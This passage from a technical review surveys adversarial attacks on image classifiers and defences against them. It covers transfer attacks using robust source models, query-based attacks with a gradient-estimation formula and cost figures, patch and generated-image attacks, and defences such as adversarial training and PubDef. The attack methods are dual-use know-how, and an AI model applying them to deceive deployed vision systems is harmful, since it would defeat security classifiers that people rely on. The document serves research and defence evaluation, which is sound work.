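One such effect is smoothness. Djilani and colleagues cite *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which examined mild adversarial training and confirmed that transfer depends on both the smoothness of the source model and how similar its gradients are to the attacked model's. On a smooth loss surface, the gradient changes slowly from point to point, so an attacker is less likely to follow a local irregularity specific to the source model. If a little adversarial training makes the surface smoother before it makes the gradients very different from an ordinary network's, the best source for attacking ordinary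 networks will be a slightly robust one. This fits the feature account, because a network that relies less on fragile patterns should also have a smoother loss surface.

### Robust sources against the strongest defences

Djilani and colleagues repeated their untargeted attacks at 4/255 with adversarially trained source models. For attacks that need one source model, they compared an adversarially trained Wide ResNet-101-2 with an ordinary one. The table gives the success rates of GHOST, a pure transfer attack that randomly disturbs the source model's internal connections so it behaves like many different models.

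| Source model | Ordinary ResNet-50 attacked | Defended Swin-L attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Wide ResNet-101-2 | 49.36% | 0.53% |
| Adversarially trained Wide ResNet-101-2 | 17.95% | 8.16% |

The robust source raised GHOST's success on Swin-L about fifteenfold, but the attack still failed on more than nine images in ten. Across all the attacks and four defended models, robust sources raised success by an average of 6.42 percentage points. Against the undefended ResNet-50, they lowered it by an average of 35.19 points, so an attacker who uses one after wrongly assuming that a model is defended will succeed much less often.

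Among attacks on Swin-L that used robust sources, Djilani and colleagues report the highest success rate for BASES. It combines several source models and queries the attacked model to adjust the weight of each, so it is not a pure transfer attack. Its untargeted success rate rose from 1.26% with ten ordinary sources to 12.55% with robust ones. The increase probably overstates what a robust source can do against an unfamiliar model, because one of the robust sources was Swin-B, a smaller version of Swin-L that the same researchers had trained with the same defence.

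LGV gained little from a robust source model. Djilani and colleagues suspect that LGV's extra training at a high learning rate removes some of the source's robustness. With a robust source, LGV's success rate against the undefended ResNet-50 also fell only from 87.39% to 81.34%.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues separated the effect of training from that of network design more cleanly. They attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with untargeted PGD at 4/255, using images that every model in the comparison had classified correctly. Attacks generated on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled it 0.4% of the time, while those generated on adversarially trained models with quite different designs (ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B) fooled it 6.8% to 7.4% of the time. The source model's training therefore mattered far more than whether it had the same design as the attacked model.

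Across all twelve pairings of these four adversarially trained models, untargeted PGD attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time on average. OPS, the strongest transfer attack on ordinary networks in the paper's tests, averaged 5.9%. PGD succeeded between 14.2% and 42.0% of the time when it could use the attacked model's own gradients, so transfer attacks succeeded only about a fifth as often as white-box attacks. ConvNeXt-B was the hardest of the four to fool, with attacks from each of the other three models succeeding at most 2.2% of the time.

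The average benefit was smaller still in the largest comparison. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine untargeted attacks on 181 models, with budgets of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They used the least robust, the median and the most robust of their defended models as sources. Against defended models, even the least effective of the three reduced accuracy more than ordinary sources did, by 1.71 percentage points on ImageNet and 4.61 on CIFAR-10.

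Fenaux and colleagues also found that the defended source's degree of robustness made little difference. Springer and colleagues saw a steady rise as robustness increased, but they started from none and moved up in small steps, whereas Fenaux and colleagues compared only sources that were already defended. Most of the benefit may come from the first few steps, which would reconcile the two results.

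### Much larger effects at a larger budget

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, report a much more worrying result. They adversarially trained networks of 36 designs. In their attacks, they used four small designs as sources and eight larger ones as attacked models, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. Their attack, MIG, replaces the gradient at the image with an average of gradients along a path from a black picture to the image. The table gives the attacked models' average accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The figures for unaltered images are averages of the individual results they list.

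| Attacked models | Unaltered images | Ordinary sources | Adversarially trained sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.88% | 26.58% |
| Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.09% | 13.16% |

Attacks from ordinary source models lowered the defended models' accuracy by about 16 points, while attacks from adversarially trained source models lowered it by about 51. When both the source and the attacked model were convolutional, the defended models were right only 9.0% of the time.

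These attacks were untargeted and had a budget of 16/255, while the defended models had trained with a budget of 2/255. Such models have so little robustness that MIG, with white-box access, reduced most of them to 25% accuracy or less even at 5/255. The experiment shows that robust sources are much better than ordinary ones at getting past a weak defence when the attack budget is large. It provides little evidence about a model like Swin-L at 4/255, and it did not directly measure how often an attacker could produce a chosen class.

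The robust sources also did better than ordinary ones against undefended models, whereas in the tests by Djilani and colleagues they did much worse. The attack budget probably explains most of the difference. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that, at 16/255, plain PGD attacks from an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled four undefended networks 78.5% of the time on average. Those from an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 6.2% against three of the same networks. At 4/255, attacks from a robust ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary one only 5.6% of the time. They warn that a large change can cause errors in many models by spoiling the image's content, without exploiting any weakness the models share.

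This objection is much weaker against targeted results. Damage to an image may well make a classifier mislabel it, but will rarely produce the label the attacker chose. The targeted attacks by Springer and colleagues at 16/255 are therefore better evidence of shared features than the larger untargeted effects at the same budget.

Awad and colleagues explain their result much as Springer and colleagues do. Awad's group mapped which pixels influenced a DenseNet-121's output for a photograph of an ostrich. The pixels that influenced the adversarially trained version were mostly on the bird's head, body and legs, while those that influenced the ordinary version were on feather texture and patches of background. If adversarially trained networks all rely on the same visible parts of an object, a change that disguises those parts should fool many of them. A few example pictures are weak evidence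 for a general mechanism, though the maps agree with those of Wang, Zheng and colleagues.

### Bugs, blind spots and doubts about features

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some adversarial examples are "adversarial bugs", blind spots that arise from one network's particular weights rather than from features of the data. These bugs are unlikely to transfer to another network, since its weights are different. Adversarial examples that do transfer are therefore more likely to involve shared features than adversarial examples in general.

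*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the feature account more directly. If non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, and the paper denies that they are real features in this sense. This criticism doesn't undermine the black-box results, because an attacker needs only patterns that two classifiers both respond to, whether or not those patterns are useful for anything else.

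Djilani and colleagues describe the same results in terms of blind spots, which are regions of image space that ordinary networks misclassify. Adversarial training teaches a model to classify many of these regions correctly. An attack built on an ordinary source model usually ends up in one of the corrected regions, while an attack built on a robust source has to find a region that adversarial training has not corrected.

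The feature account and the blind-spot account both predict that matching the source's training to the attacked model's will help, so the transfer results cannot show which is right. The gradient calculation holds under either account because it depends only on whether the two models respond to the same changes. The feature account better explains why networks with different designs respond to the same changes, and why a network can learn a class from perturbations alone.

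### What published robust models give an attacker

All the experiments with strong defences used models from RobustBench, which offers defended models for download. Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that a company that keeps its model secret may still be vulnerable if a public model was trained similarly. They add that randomly switching between several defended models may not help, since one altered image could fool them all. They also expect stronger attacks to expose weaknesses that current attacks on robust classifiers miss. Djilani and colleagues looked at the 20 highest-ranked ImageNet defences and found that none of the developers had examined whether their model could help attackers.

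Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a defender can benefit from concealing whether a model is defended. An attacker who knows can choose a matching source model instead of guessing, and a wrong guess makes the attack much weaker. On undefended ImageNet models, ordinary sources reduced accuracy by 25.05 points more on average than the best of the three defended sources. They model the choice as a game and find that disclosure alone can sometimes damage security.

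The GHOST results suggest a limit to how much a defender gains by hiding whether a model is defended. Whichever source model the attacker used, Swin-L made fewer new errors than the undefended ResNet-50, so a defender who cared only about attacks would always pick the defended model. The attacker could work this out and use a robust source model without being told that the target is defended. Secrecy helps more if the defender has another reason to leave a model undefended, such as better accuracy on ordinary images.

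Withholding robust models from the public would probably achieve little. Many are already available, and an attacker with enough computing power can train another. The models that Springer and colleagues found most useful against undefended convolutional networks were trained on perturbations so small that nobody would publish the models as serious defences. Public robust models also let defenders test against attacks built on robust sources, which older evaluations left out. Fenaux and colleagues calculate that testing with undefended sources alone can understate the accuracy lost to an attack by a factor of up to 3.73.

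Targeted attacks probably pose little remaining threat at 4/255. Djilani, Fenaux, Wang and Zheng's teams ran no targeted attacks from robust sources on strongly defended models, so any figure is an extrapolation. On undefended networks at 4/255, Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that the best average success rate fell from 14.3% for untargeted attacks to 0.3% for targeted ones. If the 5.8% average between robust models fell by the same proportion, the targeted success rate would be roughly 0.1%. This probably underestimates what a determined attacker could achieve, because the tested attacks ran for only ten steps and used one source model each. Several robust sources, hundreds of steps and an easy target class could plausibly raise the rate to a few per cent.

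The threat is greater at 16/255, where attacks built on robust source models can already make networks with plain adversarial training output the attacker's chosen label. Springer and colleagues expected that combining several slightly robust source models would make their attack stronger, but they lacked the computing power to test this.

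## Does the defence hold against queries and other kinds of image change?

A transfer attack works only if the source model resembles the attacked model. An attacker who can query the attacked model doesn't need this resemblance. The min-max problem in adversarial training covers every change within the perturbation budget, however the attacker finds it, so a query attack that succeeds within the budget is a failure of the defence. An attacker can also fool the model with changes outside the budget, but this isn't a failure of the defence, because it wasn't trained against such changes.

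### How an attacker learns from the model's answers

If the model returns a probability for every class, the attacker can estimate its gradient by trial and error. In the method used in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, the attacker draws a random pattern u the size of the image. They query the image once with a little of the pattern added and once with the same amount subtracted, and compare the two probabilities for the target class. Repeating this with n patterns gives the estimate

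g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [ P(t | x + σu_i) − P(t | x − σu_i) ] · u_i

P(t | x) is the probability of the target class t for image x, and σ sets the strength of the patterns. Each pattern counts positively if it raises this probability and negatively if it lowers it. The attacker then takes a PGD step along the signs of g and repeats the process.

Each gradient estimate is poor. With 50 patterns (100 queries) on an image of 150,528 values, its cosine similarity with the true gradient is typically about √(50/150,528), or 0.018. But the errors differ from step to step and partly cancel out, while the parts that point along the true gradient add up. The attacker slowly recovers the gradient of the attacked model itself, whereas a transfer attacker has to use another model's.

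If a model returns only its top label and that label's probability, the attacker at first learns nothing about the target class. The attacker therefore starts from a photograph of the target class that the model already labels correctly. They then alternate between making this photograph more like the original image and raising the target's probability, while keeping the target as the top label.

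If the model returns only a label, the attacker adds random noise to many copies of the image and uses the share that still receives the target label as a substitute for the probability. Each probability in the gradient estimate therefore takes many queries.

The table gives the results for targeted attacks on an ordinary Inception-v3, with random target classes and a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255.

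| What the model returns | Targeted success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The same paper quotes a commercial price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, the median attack would cost about $22 with full probabilities and about $6,500 with labels only. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) notes that image-recognition services often return scores for their top few labels, which means many attackers would not have to pay the label-only cost.

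### Why a chosen class takes more queries

*Improving Query Efficiency of Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2020) compares untargeted and targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs. Its best attack needed 867 queries to cause any wrong label and 8,001 to produce a randomly chosen one, about nine times as many. The older attacks it tested showed a similar gap.

This is partly because the target class starts further behind. In the toy example, truck starts eight times as far behind cat as fox does. The attacker also gets a weaker signal at the start. When a class's score rises by a small amount, its probability p rises by about p(1 − p) times that amount. This factor is 0.24 for cat, whose probability an untargeted attacker tries to lower, and 0.011 for truck. The attacker can restore the signal by taking logarithms of the probabilities, unless the service rounds them.

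### Combining queries with source models

Hybrid attacks use a source model to choose candidate changes to an image, then query the attacked model to find out which ones work. *Guessing Smart* (2018) adds a source model to the Boundary Attack, which uses only the attacked model's output label. In the Boundary Attack, the attacker starts from a photograph of the target class and moves it towards the original image in random steps, keeping only steps after which the attacked model still outputs the target class. The hybrid version uses the source model's gradient to make steps in promising directions more likely.

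The test used 1,000 ImageNet images with random target classes. Transfer alone succeeded on at most 9% of them, and the unguided Boundary Attack succeeded on 33% after 15,000 queries. The guided attack beat both, although its source model was an ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2 that had done badly in the transfer test.

A poor source model can still usefully guide a query attack. In an image of 150,528 values, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.003 with the attacked model's gradient. A source gradient with a similarity of 0.05 would usually fail in a transfer attack, but its similarity is still almost 20 times that of a random direction.

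### Query attacks on adversarially trained networks

Djilani and colleagues ran two pure query attacks and two hybrids on the same defended models as their transfer attacks. Square, the strongest, picks a random square in the image, raises or lowers the values inside it by the full budget, and keeps the change if the model's scores move in the right direction. It does not estimate gradients, so gradient masking cannot mislead it. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) describes a related search that achieved about 4% more untargeted success on an ordinary Inception-v3 than the earlier Bandits attack, with 30% fewer queries.

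SignFlip uses only the classifier's predicted labels and randomly reverses the direction of some of its pixel changes. TREMBA trains a generator on four ordinary source models, then uses queries to search among the generator's outputs. BASES uses queries to adjust how much weight it gives each of ten ordinary source models. Square and SignFlip were limited to 1,000 queries per image. The table gives untargeted success rates at 4/255.

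| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Defended ResNet-50 | Defended Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.04% | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| SignFlip | 40% or less | 4.29% | 1.65% |
| TREMBA | 89.56% | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| BASES | 81.08% | 2.83% | 1.26% |

The 79.04% for Square is less certain than the other figures. Djilani and colleagues write that adversarial training cut Square's success from 79.04% to 16.06%. The 16.06% matches the defended ResNet-50 at 4/255, so the 79.04% almost certainly belongs to the ordinary ResNet-50 at the same budget. But elsewhere they say that Square reached 79% at 16/255 with twice as many queries, without naming the network. If they meant the defended one, the defence would fail on most images at that budget. In their discussion, they say only that Square exceeded 20% against standard adversarial training at 16/255.

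At 4/255, Square changed about eight times as many of Swin-L's labels as the best transfer attack from an ordinary source model, which changed 1.14%. RobustBench ranks the networks at this budget, so these are attacks the defence is meant to stop. Square did about as well as the momentum attack with an adversarially trained source model, which changed 8.94%, so an attacker with 1,000 queries doesn't need such a model to get a similar result.

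Square may simply struggle against the strongest defences because they leave fewer successful changes to find. AutoAttack changed 43.84% of the defended ResNet-50's labels and 25.98% of Swin-L's. Square changed just over a third as many on ResNet-50 and exactly a third as many on Swin-L. Djilani and colleagues suggest instead that Square struggles because these defences' decision boundaries differ from the source model's, but this cannot be right, since Square has no source model.

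The hybrids did best on the ordinary network but much worse than Square on the defended ones. They probably failed there because they search only among changes derived from their source models. When those models are ordinary, few of the changes work on a defended network. Robust source models raised TREMBA's success on Swin-L from 1.25% to 4.40%, a smaller gain than BASES made.

TREMBA became much more effective with a larger perturbation budget. At 16/255, it changed 32.67% of the defended ResNet-50's labels and 16.41% of Swin-L's. The Swin-L figure is more than twice that of the best transfer attack from an ordinary source model.

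Djilani and colleagues call the effect of more queries negligible, which is fair for BASES but not for TREMBA. Doubling the queries at 16/255 raised TREMBA's success rate to 37.79% on the ResNet-50 and to 20.46% on Swin-L, a relative increase of a quarter for Swin-L. At 4/255, quadrupling the queries to roughly 16,000 per image raised its success rate on the ResNet-50 from 3.56% to 5.24%. The BASES test shows little about queries, because the team quadrupled the number of attack steps on the source models instead.

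All four attacks in these tests were untargeted. Targeted versions would need far more than 1,000 queries if the ninefold difference on ImageNet also holds for defended networks. But extra queries help only up to a point, because the white-box limit on targeted success also applies to query attacks.

The choice of target class probably matters even more here than in transfer. Most of Square's label changes were presumably to the runner-up class, so an attacker targeting that class might succeed nearly 8.65% of the time on Swin-L. An attacker targeting a random class would probably succeed far less often, because most classes can't be reached with a small budget.

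Images from query attacks can also be fragile. Panebianco and colleagues used the Square attack to make an undefended ResNet-152 label cats as dogs, with a large perturbation budget of 0.1 (about 25/255). It failed on only 13 of 150 photographs. But after JPEG compression, about 85% of its images lost 0.05 or more in confidence, which the researchers counted as a noticeable loss. An attacker who knows what processing to expect could reduce this problem by querying with compressed images from the start. Some defences also try to detect the queries.

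### Changes measured in another norm

Training against small changes to every pixel does not guarantee safety against large changes to a few, because a change can be small in one norm and large in another. With pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, changing every value in a standard ImageNet input by 4/255 gives an L2 norm of 6.1. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives an L2 norm of only 1, but that change is more than 60 times an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

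A classifier can be safe against small changes to every input value but not against larger changes to a few. Suppose that in each of two linear classifiers, the absolute weight differences between the correct class and the target class add up to 40, and the target trails by 2 points. An L-infinity attacker limited to 4/255 can narrow that gap by at most 0.63 points, so both classifiers are safe. The first spreads its weight differences evenly over all 150,528 input values. The second puts half the total on just ten values, with a difference of 2 on each. An attacker who changes those ten values by 0.5 shifts the gap by 10 points and produces the target class. The same change to any ten values of the first classifier shifts the gap by only about 0.001 points.

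L-infinity training penalises these classifiers equally, and may even make the second more likely. In a linear classifier, it penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which tends to leave a few large weights and many near zero. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found many near-zero gradient values in adversarially trained networks, which is consistent with this, although deep networks are not linear.

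*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses L1-based changes against the network of Mądry and colleagues, which was trained on MNIST with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, meaning that no pixel could change by more than 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues showed that rounding each pixel to black or white gives similar protection at that budget. But rounding fails if an attack raises a black pixel to 0.6, which rounds to white. An L1 attack that changes any pixel by more than 0.3 falls outside the robustness that Mądry and colleagues claimed. It also shows how narrow that claim was, particularly on MNIST, where a person can still read a digit with a few stray grey dots.

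Robustness carries over between norms to some extent. In tests by Naseer's and Springer's teams, some of the networks that resisted L-infinity transfer attacks had been trained only on L2 changes. These results cover only transfer attacks, and an attacker with gradients or queries could probably find changes that attacks built on ordinary source models missed. The results also give little evidence about whether a network trained on L-infinity changes would resist L1 or L2 attacks.

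Developers can try to extend the protection to other kinds of image change. According to Djilani and colleagues, Singh and colleagues changed the first layers of their networks and the training scheme to improve robustness to L1 and L2 attacks, which were absent from training. One of these models, a small vision transformer, ranked twelfth on RobustBench, with 48.08% robust accuracy against L-infinity attacks at 4/255. It therefore gained wider protection while remaining robust to L-infinity attacks, the usual kind, although larger models resisted those better.

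### Patches and generated images

A patch attacker changes one region of the image as much as they like and leaves the rest alone. They could print the patch and stick it on a real object, whereas an attacker who makes tiny changes to every pixel normally needs access to the image file. Adversarial Scratches, an attack that Panebianco and colleagues cite, also makes visible changes, by drawing curves over the image.

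In the toy classifier with equal weight differences adding up to 100, changing every pixel value by up to 4/255 shifts the scores by at most 1.6. A patch that covers 5% of the image and changes each value there by half the full scale shifts them by 2.5. In a real network, the attacker can also put the patch where the model is most sensitive. Such a patch exceeds the limit of 4/255, so its success wouldn't show that a defence trained at that limit had failed within it, but it would matter to anyone relying on the defence to protect a camera.

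A patch can show an object from the target class. If a patch adds a school bus to a photo of a dog and the classifier answers "school bus", it has arguably made no mistake. This problem affects the newest targeted results on generated images.

In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) drop the perturbation budget. They start with a picture of a particular subject, such as a dog or a backpack, and use the image generator FLUX to repaint the background with a second object, which they call a carrier. In their most transferable method, FLUX generates the new background over 50 steps, and during the last 15 the attacker also uses the gradient of an ordinary ResNet-50 to push the picture towards the target class.

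Jiang and colleagues combined 20 subjects with 30 target classes and tested the pictures on five other networks (ResNet-101, VGG-19, Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B). The method had an average targeted success rate of 30.08%. This is not directly comparable with the near-zero rates on defended models. The researchers used a more generous measure, counting a success if the target class was among the model's five most probable labels, and they do not describe any of the five networks as adversarially trained.

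The average also combines a success rate of 55.07% when the carrier belonged to the target class with a rate of 5.10% when it was a different object, such as a minivan where the target class was "ambulance". Before the attack, the target class was already among the networks' top five labels for about 36% of the pictures with a carrier from that class, averaged over all three methods in the paper. Leaving out all pictures that already had the target in the top five lowers the overall success rate from 30.08% to 26.15%.

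Jiang and colleagues also asked people to pick the main subject of each picture, and in 5,398 of 5,400 cases the majority picked the original one. This shows that the added object, called the carrier, rarely became the main subject, but not that a classifier would be wrong to name it. In a test of another of their methods, painting the carrier white stopped 52.8% of the successful attacks from producing the target class as the top label, so much of the evidence for that class was in the carrier.

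Adversarial training may do little against a carrier from the target class. If defended networks rely on the visible shapes of objects, as the feature account implies, a recognisable school bus contains the shapes they use to classify it. Adversarial training might help more when the carrier is a different object and the attack relies on subtler changes made with the ResNet-50's gradient. Running the same pictures through a defended network would test both predictions.

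## What does adversarial training cost, and do other defences do better?

Adversarial training lowers a classifier's accuracy on unaltered images and, when it uses a ten-step attack, takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training. These drawbacks are smaller for several other defences, and one resisted untargeted transfer attacks much better than adversarial training did. But researchers have tested most of these defences only against untargeted attacks, and some stop working once the attacker obtains the weights or learns which filter the defender uses.

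### Accuracy lost on unaltered images

The loss in clean accuracy grows with the training budget. Naseer and colleagues measured it for the ResNet-50s in their targeted tests. The table lists each model's clean accuracy and the targeted success rate of their four-source generators against it at 16/255.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Points lost | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
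| Ordinary | 76.15% | – | – |
| Adversarial, L2 0.1 | 74.78% | 1.37 | 74.95% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity 0.5/255 | 73.73% | 2.42 | 14.23% |
| Adversarial, L2 0.5 | 73.16% | 2.99 | 7.62% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity 1/255 | 72.05% | 4.10 | 1.24% |

Networks that lost more accuracy were harder to fool, whichever norm their developers used. The same generators fooled an ordinary Wide ResNet more than 90% of the time, so adversarial training provided most of the available protection against this attack while lowering accuracy by about four points.

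Training at the budgets that RobustBench tests lowers clean accuracy far more. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) report 63.0% clean accuracy for the most robust ResNet-50 on the ranking at the time, and 80.4% for an undefended one. The difference is 17.4 points, though some of it reflects better ordinary training of the undefended network. Compared with the 76.15% network in the table, the loss is about 13 points. The eight designs that Awad's team attacked had lost 14 points on average at a training budget of only 2/255, so the budget alone does not determine the loss.

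Djilani and colleagues write that very large networks and heavy data augmentation now allow strong adversarial training without loss of clean accuracy. Their experiments do not test this, because they did not compare the adversarially trained Swin-L with an ordinarily trained one. A large defended network can match the clean accuracy of a small undefended one and still be less accurate than it would have been without the defence.

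Poor training can also make adversarial training appear to lose more clean accuracy than it needs to. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates, by training a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The network reached 78.60% clean accuracy and 45.81% accuracy under white-box attacks with SGD, the usual choice, but only 65.18% and 39.64% with AdamW, which is popular for ordinary training. Muon, a newer optimiser, nearly matched SGD on this network, but SGD remained better on ImageNet.

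Training a network to resist attacks in a second norm can make it less accurate under attacks in the first. The SGD network was trained only on L-infinity changes, and L1 attacks cut its accuracy to 8.05%. Training on both kinds of change raised that figure to 52.15% but lowered accuracy under L-infinity attacks from 45.81% to 40.84%.

### Extra computation

In ordinary training, the developer calculates one gradient per image on each pass through the data. Training against a ten-step attack takes eleven, ten to alter the image and one to update the weights. Training against the 30-step attack that Xie's team used takes 31, and single-step training takes two. The amount of computation therefore depends directly on the number of steps and only indirectly on the perturbation budget. A larger budget may need more steps, because the gradient at the original image predicts the loss less accurately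 further from that image.

Yan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 100 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. For each batch, they drew either a 10-step L-infinity attack or a 15-step L1 attack. If they drew each equally often, the run needed about 1.7 billion gradient calculations, compared with 128 million for ordinary training. They limited their ImageNet experiments to this one design because they lacked the computing power for more.

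### How much robustness a targeted attack calls for

The min-max problem demands the correct label after every change within the budget:

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

A defender who fears only black-box targeted attacks can settle for less:

f(x + δ) ≠ t for every δ the attacker can find without the weights

Such a network may make other mistakes and may have weaknesses that only a white-box attacker would find. The network trained at 1/255 seems to be an example, since the generators almost never made it output the target class at 16/255.

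A larger model can improve worst-case robustness without adding protection against black-box attacks. Swin-L has more than twice as many parameters as Swin-B (197 million against 88 million), and its robust accuracy at 4/255 is higher (59.56% against 56.16%). But in Djilani and colleagues' untargeted tests at the same perturbation limit, the momentum attack changed 0.56% of Swin-L's labels and 0.37% of Swin-B's, while Square changed 8.65% and 8.71%, respectively.

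Light adversarial training is riskier if the attacker can send queries or has robust source models, neither of which Naseer and colleagues tested. The Square attack changed 16.05% of the labels of a ResNet-50 trained to withstand perturbations of 4/255, nearly twice its rate on the Swin models. A network trained at 1/255 would probably do worse. Training with a small perturbation budget preserves accuracy, but it relies on the attacker having neither query access nor robust source models.

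### Training against public source models

Sitawarin and colleagues go further and give up white-box robustness altogether. They assume that the defender keeps the weights secret and that the attacker can use any public model as a source but cannot train or fine-tune one. They also assume that the attacker cannot send enough queries for a query attack.

They treat the contest as a game. The attacker chooses one of *s* public source models and one of *a* attack methods, which gives *s* × *a* possible strategies. In the simplest version, the defender trains one network against each strategy and chooses among the networks at random. Suppose there are two strategies, and each network labels 90% of images correctly under the strategy it was trained against but only 50% under the other. If the defender always uses the same network, the attacker will choose the strategy that network wasn't trained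 against, and accuracy will be 50%. If the defender picks either network with equal probability, accuracy will be 70% whatever the attacker does.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that both players in such a game have a best random strategy, which standard linear programming finds. In an example by Sitawarin and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with four source models and PGD as the only attack, the best random choice among four networks gave 73.0% accuracy.

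One network trained on all four attacks did much better, with 90.4% to 96.3% accuracy depending on the attack. The developer chooses its weights to solve

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + Σ π_i · L(θ, x_i, y) ]

Here x_i is the image that strategy i produces, and π_i is the probability that the attacker uses that strategy. No efficient method is known for finding the best π, so in this example the researchers gave every strategy equal weight. The altered images come from fixed models, so the developer can make them all in advance instead of computing new ones for every batch. Ensemble adversarial training also used fixed models, but with single-step attacks and ordinary source models.

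The finished defence, PubDef, trains against one public model from each of four groups: ordinary models, those adversarially trained in the L-infinity norm, those adversarially trained in the L2 norm, and those trained to withstand common image corruptions. On ImageNet the researchers left out the L2 group because they found few such models. The variety of the models mattered more than their number. Going from one model per group to two, three or all 24 public models raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about as much.

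Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that 50 passes of PubDef training take 26T, where T is the time for one pass of adversarial training, compared with 50T for adversarial training. Making the altered images accounts for 16T of the 26T, and the developer can reuse them for other networks. Their formula counts ten PGD steps as T, so 50 passes of ordinary training would take about 5T. PubDef therefore takes about half as long as adversarial training but five times as long as ordinary training.

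To test it, they made attacks from 24 public models, half of them robust, using 11 methods on each. The table shows ImageNet accuracy under the most damaging of the 264 combinations of model and method. All the attacks were untargeted, and all the attacked networks were ResNet-50s.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 63.0% | 36.2% |
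| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef beat adversarial training by 15.6 points on unaltered images and 26.8 points under attack. The size of the second lead calls for some caution, because the main text of *PubDef* specifies L-infinity changes but doesn't state how large they could be. The adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack was 36.2%, barely above the 34.96% that Djilani and colleagues list for what appears to be the same network under AutoAttack at 4/255. Transfer attacks rarely reduce accuracy almost as much as white-box attacks do. The *PubDef* test may have allowed larger changes, or one of the robust source models may have been closely related to the attacked network.

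### Source models that PubDef has not seen

PubDef's ImageNet training used PGD attacks from only three of the 24 models. Its accuracy was 70.6% under the worst of those attacks and 63.0% under the worst of the others, so unfamiliar models and methods together lowered accuracy by 7.6 points. However, the other 21 models were not completely unfamiliar, because the researchers had tried attacks from every public model when choosing the three and had replaced one of their first choices as a result.

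Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that nobody can test a classifier against every possible source model. They recommend testing with some source models that respond to images much as the attacked model does and some that respond very differently. Their measure of similarity is centred kernel alignment, which compares two networks' internal responses to the same images and gives a score from 0 to 1. They report no experiments. The results with robust source models suggest that testers should also vary how the source models were trained, because choosing them by this score alone might not ensure that variety.

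The most dangerous unlisted source model is probably a PubDef network that the attacker trains privately. Sitawarin and colleagues exclude attackers who can train models, but acknowledge that a privately trained source might get past the defence. Their code is public, and PGD with white-box access cuts a PubDef network's accuracy to 0%. If two PubDef networks share many of their weaknesses, an attacker could find those weaknesses on one and exploit them on the other. The test covered an attacker who knew enough about the defence to pick the best of the 264 attacks, but not one who could build a new source model in response.

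It also did not include targeted attacks. PubDef probably stops many of them, since forcing a chosen class is harder than causing any error. But the network was trained on untargeted changes, and a change that makes it label a cat as a school bus may look quite different from one that only stops it from labelling the cat correctly.

PubDef needs separate protection against query-based attacks. On CIFAR-10, the untargeted Square attack with 1,000 queries cut PubDef's accuracy from 96.1% to 8.8%, and an adversarially trained network's from 85.3% to 67.3%. One form of protection is to add random noise to every incoming image, which makes the model's outputs less informative to an attacker. With the stronger of two noise levels, accuracy under the same attack was 79.8% for PubDef and 78.9% for the adversarially trained network. The noise also lowered PubDef's accuracy on unaltered images to 88.9%,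 and its lead on those images shrank from 10.8 points to 3.9. An attacker who suspects noise can send each image several times and average the outputs, though this takes more queries.

### Ensembles with different weaknesses

A defender can also average the scores of several networks. With two networks, an attack that raises the target margin by 4 points on one and leaves the other unchanged raises the average by only 2. The defence works best if the networks have different weaknesses, which two training methods aim for. DVERGE (2020) trains each network to resist changes that exploit the other networks' non-robust features. TRS (2021) penalises similar gradients between networks and also smooths their loss surfaces.

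Sitawarin and colleagues combined both methods with adversarial training and tested the resulting defences against their untargeted transfer attacks. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% |
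| DVERGE | 87.6% | 59.6% | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| TRS | 86.9% | 66.7% | 63.9% | 39.1% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the TRS and DVERGE ensembles were both slightly more accurate than a single adversarially trained network on unaltered images, but less accurate under attack. TRS did help on CIFAR-100. DVERGE's result there mostly reflects failed training, since the ensemble could hardly label unaltered images correctly. The team lacked the resources to train either ensemble on ImageNet.

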